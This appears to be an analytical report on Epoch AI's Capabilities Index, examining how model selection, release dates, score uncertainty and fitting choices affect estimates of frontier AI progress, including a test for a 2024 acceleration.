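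Epoch AI's December 2025 table left out some model versions. It had one row for DeepSeek-V3, dated March 2025, while the later table has a December 2024 version at 133.1 and a March 2025 version at 137.1. It also had one row for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score that the later table lists for the September version. This discrepancy can affect the estimated date of the acceleration.

Following a product name can be just as misleading. On a chart of OpenAI's numbered GPT models, scores rise from 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to 150 for GPT-5 in August, a gain of more than 12 points in just over five months. OpenAI had already made most of that gain with o1 (142.7) and o3 (147.1), which the chart omits because they belong to a separate product line.

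OpenAI sells Pro versions of some models, which spend more computation on each answer. They work much like an additional effort setting, but Epoch AI gives them their own rows because they have their own names. Five of the 13 reasoning models on the record list are OpenAI Pro versions. Their advantage over the standard versions has grown, from 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 3.0 points for GPT-5.5 Pro.

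Removing those five Pro versions and rebuilding the list of records from the remaining models lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year, by this report's calculation. Removing small variants raises the slope, because the first reasoning record then belongs to o1-preview instead of o1-mini, which scored 0.9 points higher on the same day. With the Pro versions already removed, this change raises the slope from 13.2 to 13.5. Neither choice comes close to eliminating the difference from the non-reasoning rate.

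### Release dates

A model can have separate dates for its announcement, preview, API access and general release. Artificial Analysis dates GPT-6 Astra's release to 3 September 2026. OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of organisations, with API and general access to follow over the next few days.

The right date depends on the question. General release is best for studying what the public could use, and API access marks the point when independent testing becomes practical. Announcement dates are easy to find, but the only scores available then may be the developer's. The documentation for Epoch AI's database of models defines the date field as the "publication, announcement, or release date", which covers all of these. The database uses the 15th if only the month is known and 1 July if only the year is known.

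Epoch AI's two published tables disagree about several models:

| Model | Date in the December 2025 table | Date in the September 2026 table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 9 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 9 days earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025) | 17 June 2025 | 5 June 2025 | 12 days earlier |
| Grok-3 mini | 9 April 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 76 days later |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 13 December 2023 | 64 days earlier |
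| Falcon-40B | 15 March 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 71 days later |

Of these, only the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is on the record list. Moving its date back to 9 April changes the reasoning slope by less than 0.1 points a year. A 76-day error in the date of a record-setting model would matter more, because at 14 points a year the frontier gains about 3 points in that time. That is larger than ten of the twelve steps between consecutive reasoning records.

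The choice of dates can also change which models count as records. The December table labels the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro as previews, but not the June version. An analyst who excluded previews would date the model from June, by which time o3 had overtaken it. The table also labels Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's other record-setter, as a preview, so this rule would leave the company with no reasoning records.

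None of these dates shows when a developer first had the capability. GPT-6 Astra's training data end on 30 April 2026, four months before its release, and the developer may have finished training at any point in between. A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster. If developers cut the delay from six months to three over two years, 24 months of technical progress would appear in 21 months of releases, and the measured rate would be 14% too high.

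### Models that are not public

Some models are missing from the chart. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports only models it can test, which excludes any that a company uses solely in-house. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Epoch AI's September table has no row for it. The table does include Claude Fable 5, which set the record of 162.5 on 9 June and which Artificial Analysis called the first publicly available model of the Mythos class. If Mythos Preview was about as capable, the frontier reached that level six to ten weeks earlier than the chart shows.

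When a developer holds a strong model back, the line of record scores stays flat and then jumps on the day of release. This distorts the long-run slope only if the gap between internal and public models changes. The slope understates progress while the gap widens and overstates it while the gap closes, because earlier progress is then counted in the current rate. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. The reference page *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

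A model can also be withdrawn after release. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points but was unavailable, and the best available model had 56. A line showing the highest score to date stays at 60, while a line showing the best available model drops to 56. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the 60 is the score of the two models together.

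### Models with too few or doubtful scores

Epoch AI keeps Ho and colleagues' minimum of four benchmark scores per model and leaves out models from before 2023, when results are sparse. In its December 2025 analysis, it relaxed the minimum to three for those early models, although every model it placed at the frontier still had at least four. Rankings barely changed, with Claude 3 Haiku moving the most, from 97th to 102nd place.

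The four-benchmark minimum affects the right-hand edge of the chart most. A new model doesn't appear until four benchmarks have results for it, so the latest weeks are incomplete, and the lack of a new record there is weak evidence of a slowdown. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee a precise score. The December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash set a non-reasoning record by 0.9 points, but the 90% confidence interval for its score was more than 12 points wide.

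Scores that developers report themselves carry a further risk, because they can differ from independent measurements. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different test settings. On a four-option test with a slope of 3, that gap would shift the model's ECI score by about 4 points if the score depended on that test alone. Such gaps seem unusual. Epoch AI found close agreement in most cases when it compared developers' GPQA figures with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025. But GPQA is a simple question-and-answer test, so this is weaker evidence about agent tests, where the software around the model has a large effect on the score. An analyst should therefore use independent results where they exist and mark the rest as self-reported.

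### Four ways to prepare the data

With scores and dates settled, the analyst still has to choose which models the line should pass through. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- Records at release: frontier models only.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- Daily maximum: one value for each day, equal to the best score released so far.
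- Daily interpolation: one value for each day, on a straight line between one record and the next.

Frontier plots usually use models that set a record at release, but this includes every model that did so by luck or by a small margin. Using named releases keeps disappointing models as well as successful ones, but it requires a judgement about which models are "main" and leaves out all other developers. The daily series give equal weight to equal stretches of time, so a burst of releases does not dominate the fit.

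The daily maximum has a defect that matters when releases become more frequent. In a hypothetical example, the best model inside the laboratories starts at 100 and improves by one point a month. Developers release their best model in months 0, 6 and 12, and every month after that.

| Month | Best model in the laboratories | Daily maximum | Daily interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 100 | 103 |
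| 9 | 109 | 106 | 109 |
| 15 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 21 | 121 | 121 | 121 |

The daily maximum rises by 6 points, then 9, then 6. Progress appears to speed up by half in the middle period because the released models stopped lagging behind the laboratories, which improved at the same rate throughout. Interpolation removes this apparent speed-up. Records at release also fall on the correct line here, but 12 of the 15 come from the second year, so that year would dominate the fit if the two years had differed.

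Frequent releases can also raise the record through random error, which interpolation does not fix. Suppose developers release four equally capable models in a quarter instead of one, and each score has a random error of 2 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average, and the record will keep that error until developers release a better model.

The pace of record-setting releases did change on the ECI. After GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly a year passed before another non-reasoning model, Claude 3 Opus, beat it by 0.3 points. Non-reasoning models then set eight more records in the next twelve months.

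Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions hold under all four preparations. This is useful evidence that release frequency alone did not produce the acceleration, but it is weaker than four separate confirmations. Both daily series are built from the same list of records, so only the named releases bring in a different selection of models. All four preparations also use the same best-setting scores and release dates, so any bias from rising thinking effort affects all four.

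## How scores have moved across model generations and developers

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives every model's score from a single fit of the index, so each developer's gains over time can be compared without mixing scores from different dates. All scores below come from that table unless another date is given. The differences, durations and lags were calculated for this report. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

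### Five developers since 2023

Each cell shows the developer's best model up to that date.

| Up to | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | GPT-4: 126.2 | Claude Instant: 121.1 | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 116.9 | DeepSeek Coder 33B: 95.6 | Llama 2-70B: 113.6 |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o: 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 127.2 | DeepSeek-V2: 124.6 | Llama 3-70B: 122.6 |
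| Dec 2024 | o1: 142.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct): 134.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135.2 | DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | Llama 3.1-405B: 129.0 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro: 147.5 | Claude Opus 4: 143.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun): 145.8 | DeepSeek-R1 (May): 142.0 | Llama 4 Maverick: 133.0 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.5: 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro: 153.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 146.5 | Llama 4 Maverick: 133.0 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 154.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 149.2 | Muse Spark: 152.6 |
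| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 157.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813: 155.2 | Muse Spark 1.2: 155.2 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o came fourteen months after GPT-4 and scored only 2.6 points higher. Their intervals (120.8–130.1 for GPT-4, 124.2–130.7 for GPT-4o) overlap so much that the gain could be zero. Seven months later, o1 scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-4o. Scores then rose to 147.1 with o3, 150 with GPT-5 and 158.7 with the standard version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

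Anthropic started further back, with Claude 3 Opus scoring 126.5, roughly equal to GPT-4, almost a year after GPT-4's release. The company reached 141.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then took nine months to gain another 8 points with Opus 4.5. It gained the next 12.5 points with Fable 5 in six and a half months.

Google came within 1.6 points of the record in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by August it was more than 5 points behind. The table has no new Gemini Pro model after February, only models from the Flash and Flash-Lite lines, which Google builds to be fast and cheap. The wider gap therefore partly reflects which models Google chose to release.

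The gap between the highest and lowest of the five companies' best scores was 7.4 points in June 2024, 22.1 at the end of 2025 and 7.3 in August 2026. A 7-point gap represents more than a year of progress at the frontier's pace before reasoning models, which was 6 points a year, but about six months at the later pace of 14 points a year.

### The step to each developer's first reasoning model

The next table follows each company's own record and shows three consecutive steps in it, with the number of days each one took.

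| Developer | Step before | Step to first reasoning model | Step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.2 in 85 days (GPT-4o, Aug 2024) | +7.6 in 37 days (o1-mini) | +6.0 in 96 days (o1) |
| Anthropic | +4.3 in 124 days (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024) | +7.5 in 125 days (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | +1.2 in 87 days (Claude Opus 4) |
| DeepSeek | +8.5 in 233 days (DeepSeek-V3) | +6.6 in 25 days (DeepSeek-R1) | +2.3 in 128 days (DeepSeek-R1, May 2025) |
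| Google | +2.5 in 78 days (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +1.0 in 41 days (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | +8.4 in 69 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The first reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored 6.6 to 7.6 points higher than each company's previous best model, and their intervals lie entirely above those of the earlier models. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an interval of 129.9–138.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of 139.7–143.1, so the intervals allow a gain of anywhere from 1 to 13 points.

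Anthropic's row is the easiest to interpret because its first two steps took almost exactly the same time. The reasoning step was 1.7 times the size of the one before. Progress then slowed to 8.2 points in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 7.8 points in the eight months before the October 2024 model. Up to the end of 2025, Anthropic's history looks more like a one-off jump than a faster yearly rate. The faster rate appears only in its 2026 models.

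Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, came from the small Flash line. Its score is barely distinguishable from that of the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is very imprecise. Google's large gain came ten weeks later with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta has no comparable step. Its table entries stop at Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and resume a year later with Muse Spark, which scored 19.5 points higher. Many things besides reasoning could have changed at Meta in that year. Epoch AI's simplified classification counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including Llama 4, which Meta built as an ordinary chat model.

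### Scores since September 2026

Several stronger models have appeared since Epoch AI published its table. Their index scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and from Epoch AI's later newsletters of 23 October and 11 November.

| Model | Lee | 23 October | 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 | 169 |
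| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 169 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 168 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 166 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra gained 3 points and Fable 5.1 gained 2 between the first two readings, although neither was a new model. Subtracting Fable 5's 162.5 in the September table from Fable 5.2's 174 would therefore count some rescoring as progress. It is safer to compare models within the November reading, where Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5 points. No new leader had beaten the old one by so much since o1. Epoch AI notes that Fable 5.2's score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautions that it is a single data point.

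OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these as the two models at the top of the ECI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, publicly released on October 13, was 3 points behind the leaders that month. Fable 5.2 then widened the gap to about 8 points, assuming Argon's score stayed at 166.

As part of the November change, Epoch AI replaced its single best-fit estimate with a Bayesian one and now reports the mean of each model's distribution as its score. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about 1 point on average. The highest scores have an extra source of uncertainty because the logistic formula never quite reaches 100%, so the analyst has to lower a perfect result slightly before fitting it. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of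 cut-off affects the index. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, treating a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% would imply about 11 more ECI points if that benchmark were the only evidence. Other results for the same model reduce the effect, but the strongest models have the most perfect scores.

### What a lead is worth

GPT-4 held first place for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reporting an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

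These figures match the September table if the 17 changes include the one that put Claude 3 Opus in first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days and o1 for 104, and the median of the 16 completed stays in first place after GPT-4's is 48 days. In eight of the 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another, so The Decoder is only partly right that the short stays are a sign of much fiercer competition. From the end of February 2024 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI held first place 73% of the time, Anthropic 23% and Google 4%. Anthropic's share comes from Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.

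Most of these leads were also small. In 15 of the 17 changes of leader, the new leader's interval overlapped the old leader's (counting the two anchor models, which have no intervals, as exact). The two exceptions, o1-mini and o1, came with the arrival of reasoning models.

Overlapping intervals don't make two models equal, however. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, an analyst can estimate the chance that one model is really ahead:

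1. Divide the width of each 90% interval by 3.29 to get the standard deviation of each score.
2. Square the two standard deviations, add them and take the square root. This gives the standard deviation of the difference.
3. Divide the difference between the scores by that number and look up the probability.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 (151.3–155.1) and GPT-5 Pro, the previous leader, scored 150.3 (148.9–152.5). The difference of 2.8 points has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the chance that Gemini 3 Pro was ahead is about 96%, even though the intervals overlap. Fable 5's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro has a standard deviation of 2.7, so the chance that Fable 5 is ahead is only about 61%. When Fable 5 launched, its lead was reported as Anthropic's return to the top, and ProPakistani gave the scores as 161 and 160. Both scores have since risen by more than a point, and the gap has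 stayed about the same.

This calculation is rough because all the scores come from the same fit. If the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty is slightly wrong, the error can shift two models' scores in the same direction and leave the difference between them unchanged. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method and gives direct comparison of models as one of the main reasons for it. The method gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score in October, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored 3 points lower.

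### How many months behind

A gap in points is hard to picture, so analysts often convert it into a lag, which is the time since frontier models first reached the follower's current score.

1. Take the follower's score and release date.
2. Find the two consecutive record-setting models whose scores lie on either side of it.
3. Draw a straight line between those two records, read off the date at which it reaches the follower's score, and count the months from there to the follower's release.

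DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, released on 13 August 2026, scored 155.18. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.07 on 11 December 2025, which gives a lag of about eight months. A strict rule, which waits for a released model to score at least as high as the follower, would skip GPT-5.2 Pro because it fell 0.11 points short. It would use the next record instead, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and the lag would fall to just over six months. Interpolation avoids this sensitivity to small differences, since the straight line between the two records reaches 155.18 only five days after 11 December and the lag stays at about eight months.

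Repeating the calculation at both ends of the follower's interval shows how much the lag depends on the accuracy of its score.

| Follower | Release date | Score (90% interval) | Lag in months | Lag at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 2.7 | 2.1 to 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 (144.8–147.7) | 7.7 | 5.6 to 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | 9.1 | 6.1 to 10.6 |
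| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.9 | 3.8 to 7.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.7 | 5.4 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 Aug 2026 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 7.9 | 5.8 to 8.6 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had the shortest lag behind the frontier of the 2026 models here, at about five months. The interval around that estimate runs from under four months to over seven, so Kimi K3 could be as far behind as DeepSeek. DeepSeek was closest to the frontier in January 2025, when R1 followed o1 by a month. Its lag then grew to about nine months, and the new version of V4 Pro cut it to about eight by gaining 6 points in less than four months.

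A developer's lag behind the frontier can grow even when its scores improve. Meta's original Muse Spark was 4.9 months behind the frontier in April 2026. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 2.6 points higher in August, but its lag was almost three months longer.

The lags also depend on the frontier's own scores, whose errors the table leaves out, and on which models count as the frontier. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would be 6.9 months behind instead of 7.9. The method works worst when the record score is flat, as it was between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Two trailing models only 0.3 points apart could then have lags that differ by more than eleven months.

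The lags measured for DeepSeek and Moonshot may also be too short. Both have mostly published their models' weights, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. On a separate index of cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI measured that lag from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release, and a lag measured this way grows every day until a better open-weight model is released.

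### Small models and earlier large ones

The same approach shows how long it takes for a small model to do what once required a large one. Comparing models from the same developer, where possible, reduces the effect of some differences between companies.

| Small model | Score | Earlier large model | Score | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B (Apr 2024) | 116.3 | Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | 113.6 | 9.0 |
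| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Oct 2024) | 127.4 | Claude 3 Opus (Feb 2024) | 126.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Mar 2025) | 130.8 | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 129.0 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Oct 2025) | 143.0 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 143.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Apr 2026) | 145.0 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 8.6 |

The numbers in the open models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Gemma 3 27B has one-fifteenth as many as Llama 3.1-405B. Alibaba's two Qwen models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the second number in their names gives that amount, 3 billion for the small model and 22 billion for the large one. Anthropic does not publish sizes, but Haiku is its small line and Opus was its largest at the time.

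Small models took between five and nine months to catch up in these pairs, with no clear trend. The pairs are only a selection, and the intervals are wide enough that most of the dates could be off by months. Matching an older model from the same developer is also easier than matching the best model available. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached Opus 4's score in under five months, but by the interpolated record it was more than nine months behind the best model from any developer.

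Reasoning let small models overtake larger non-reasoning ones even faster. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 7.6 points above the best GPT-4o version, released five weeks earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters released in August 2025, scored 136.8, less than a point below GPT-4.5. Its interval (127.5–139.4) is too wide to conclude with confidence that the two models are tied.

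A smaller model can score as well as a larger one from the same release. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day in July 2026, and Inkling-Small scored 1.4 points higher on the ECI. Artificial Analysis scored the two within a point of each other on its own index and reported that Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters.

### Whether the Artificial Analysis index gives the same order

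Artificial Analysis (2026) published the top of its ranking under version 4.1.1 on 1 September 2026, the same date as Epoch AI's table. The two indices can therefore be compared without a version change in between.

| Model | Artificial Analysis v4.1.1 | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | Not in the table |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
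| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) |

Opus 5 and Fable 5 swap order between the two indices, but they are within a point of each other on both. Fable 5's safety filters may also have affected its result. When the model launched in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it refused 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, or handed them to a weaker model.

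Grok 4.6 ties with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index but scores 4.9 points lower on the ECI, where their intervals do not overlap and 14 models score higher than Grok. At the frontier's recent pace, gaining 4.9 points takes about four months. The most likely reason for the difference between the indices is that they share only some of their benchmarks.

Whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 scores higher depends on the mix of tests. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that many comparisons used an outdated version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Fable 5.1 won 66–61, while the two tied at 53 on the version then current. Astra led by 2 points on the ECI. Lee found that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The more mathematics an index includes relative to software engineering,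 the more it will favour Astra over Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second by 17 November, under version 5 of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. Both indices put the same two models at the top, but they differ on the previous generation. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2 points on the Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-6 Astra is more likely to be ahead on the ECI.

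## Testing whether the trend bent in 2024

The record score on the ECI barely moved in the year after GPT-4, and since then a new model has taken the lead every few weeks. An acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could a steady trend measured with noisy scores. In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether two straight lines fit the record scores better than one.

### How the test works

The public index starts in 2023, which leaves little history before the supposed change. For this test Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, giving 149 models over four years, and then took these steps:

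1. Keep only the models that scored higher than every earlier one. This left 17, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.
2. Choose 5,000 candidate dates for the bend. All of them lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, so the bend cannot fall at the very edge of the data.
3. For each candidate date, fit two straight lines that meet on that date, with the slopes and the height of the meeting point that give the smallest sum of squared errors.
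4. Pick the date with the smallest sum overall.

In symbols, the fitted line is

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is time in years and τ is the breakpoint, the date of the bend. Scores rise by b points a year before the breakpoint and by b + c points a year after it. If c is zero, there is no bend.

The best date for a bend in the trend was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

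Epoch AI corrected the method after publication. It had originally fitted the two lines separately and then shifted the second to meet the first, which gave a worse fit than fitting both together. The correction moved the breakpoint by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year.

### Whether two lines are better than one

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which combine a model's error with a penalty for each parameter, so that a lower value is better. With n data points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors RSS, the formulas are:

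AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

With 17 points, ln(n) is about 2.8, so BIC penalises the extra parameters more heavily than AIC does. We calculated the sums of squared errors in the table from the 17 published scores, and the same calculation reproduces Epoch AI's slopes.

| Model | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
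| Two joined lines | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The bent line scores better on both AIC and BIC. Epoch AI converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. The Bayes factor means that the observed scores are roughly six times as probable if the trend bent as if it did not, which is moderate evidence for a bend. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the frontier models, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%.

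These figures probably overstate the support for the bent line slightly. The criteria count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but a search through 5,000 dates can easily find one that fits well by chance. The formulas also assume independent errors, but each record score has to exceed the one before it.

The comparison also leaves out gradual acceleration. If progress had sped up smoothly over four years, two lines would still have fit the data better than one, and the breakpoint would not mark any event. Epoch AI acknowledged this omission and compared several curves in its April 2026 report.

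Resampling the models also gave 90% intervals for the main results:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Rate after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. All of it is above 1, so it is fairly certain that the trend sped up, but the size of the change is unclear because 1.3 times would be modest and 3.1 times enormous. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the resampling varies which models are in the data but treats each model's score as exact.

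### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues had run almost the same test in the paper that introduced the index's method. They found a breakpoint in April 2024, when progress sped up 1.95 times, from 0.352 to 0.689 raw capability units a year, or from about 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points a year. Both tests used Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so the two results are not independent.

Ho and colleagues also checked how often their method finds an acceleration that isn't there. They simulated histories with a known rate of progress, in which capability and benchmark difficulty rose steadily, then added random noise and generated the benchmark scores that such models would get. They fitted the index to those scores, drew two lines through the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

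With moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling within two to three months. But in histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the history.

Suppose the method always detects a real acceleration. Someone who initially thought an acceleration was as likely as not should raise that probability to 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 72%, after the method reports one. Someone who started at 10% should end at about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm or rule out.

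The ratio in the historical data was 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2 for raising an alarm. The difference matters little, since the threshold is arbitrary and the uncertainty in the ratio is far larger than 0.05. The false-alarm rate also doesn't carry over directly to Epoch AI's December test, which used AIC and BIC instead of a threshold for the ratio. But it does show that a ratio near 2 between two fitted slopes is weak evidence on its own.

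### The flat year after GPT-4

The best-fitting date for the bend is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should not have started before they were released.

The interval for the breakpoint is 17 months wide, but it still ends 24 days before the release of o1-preview. However, fixing the bend at 12 September does not make the fit to the 17 scores much worse. The sum of squared errors is 159, compared with 138 for the best date and 237 for a single line, so a September bend achieves about four-fifths of the best date's improvement over a single line. The slopes are then 9.1 points a year before the bend and 16.8 after it.

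The records up to April 2024 explain much of the early date:

| Model | Release | ECI in the December 2025 data | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
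| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 |

The frontier score rose almost 22 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4, or about 17 points a year. It then rose 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, or 1.4 points a year. The "before" rate of 8.3 points a year is an average of these two periods. Scores began to rise again in the spring of 2024, so any bend that ends the flat stretch has to come then, regardless of what happened in September.

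The early scores are too uncertain to establish the pattern in the table, which is fast progress, a pause and then fast progress again, with no lasting acceleration. Epoch AI warns against relying on point estimates from before 2023, and the interval for Megatron-Turing's score is 33 points wide. Progress up to GPT-4 was only about 7 points a year if measured from GPT-3.5 instead of Gopher. The five earliest records also account for nearly four-fifths of the squared error that remains after Epoch AI fits its two lines.

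Even the flat period is uncertain, because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, about 4 points below the March version. If the March version's true score were also 121.9, the gain over the 13 months after March would be 5.4 points instead of 1.5.

Leaving out the early models doesn't move the bend towards September 2024, and Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without them. Its September 2026 table starts in 2023 and contains 18 record-holders, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. For this report, we fitted two joined lines to those 18 scores. Every breakpoint between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fitted equally well, because no model set a record in between. The slope after the bend was 15.8 points a year. Fixing the bend at 12 September 2024 raised the sum of squared errors from its minimum of 31 to 91. The newer data therefore put the bend even further from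 September 2024.

### How a sudden jump moves the breakpoint

That mismatch most likely arises because the two lines have to meet. If scores jump when a new kind of model appears, joined lines cannot reproduce the jump. The closest fit starts the steeper line early, so that it has reached the new models' scores by the time they arrive.

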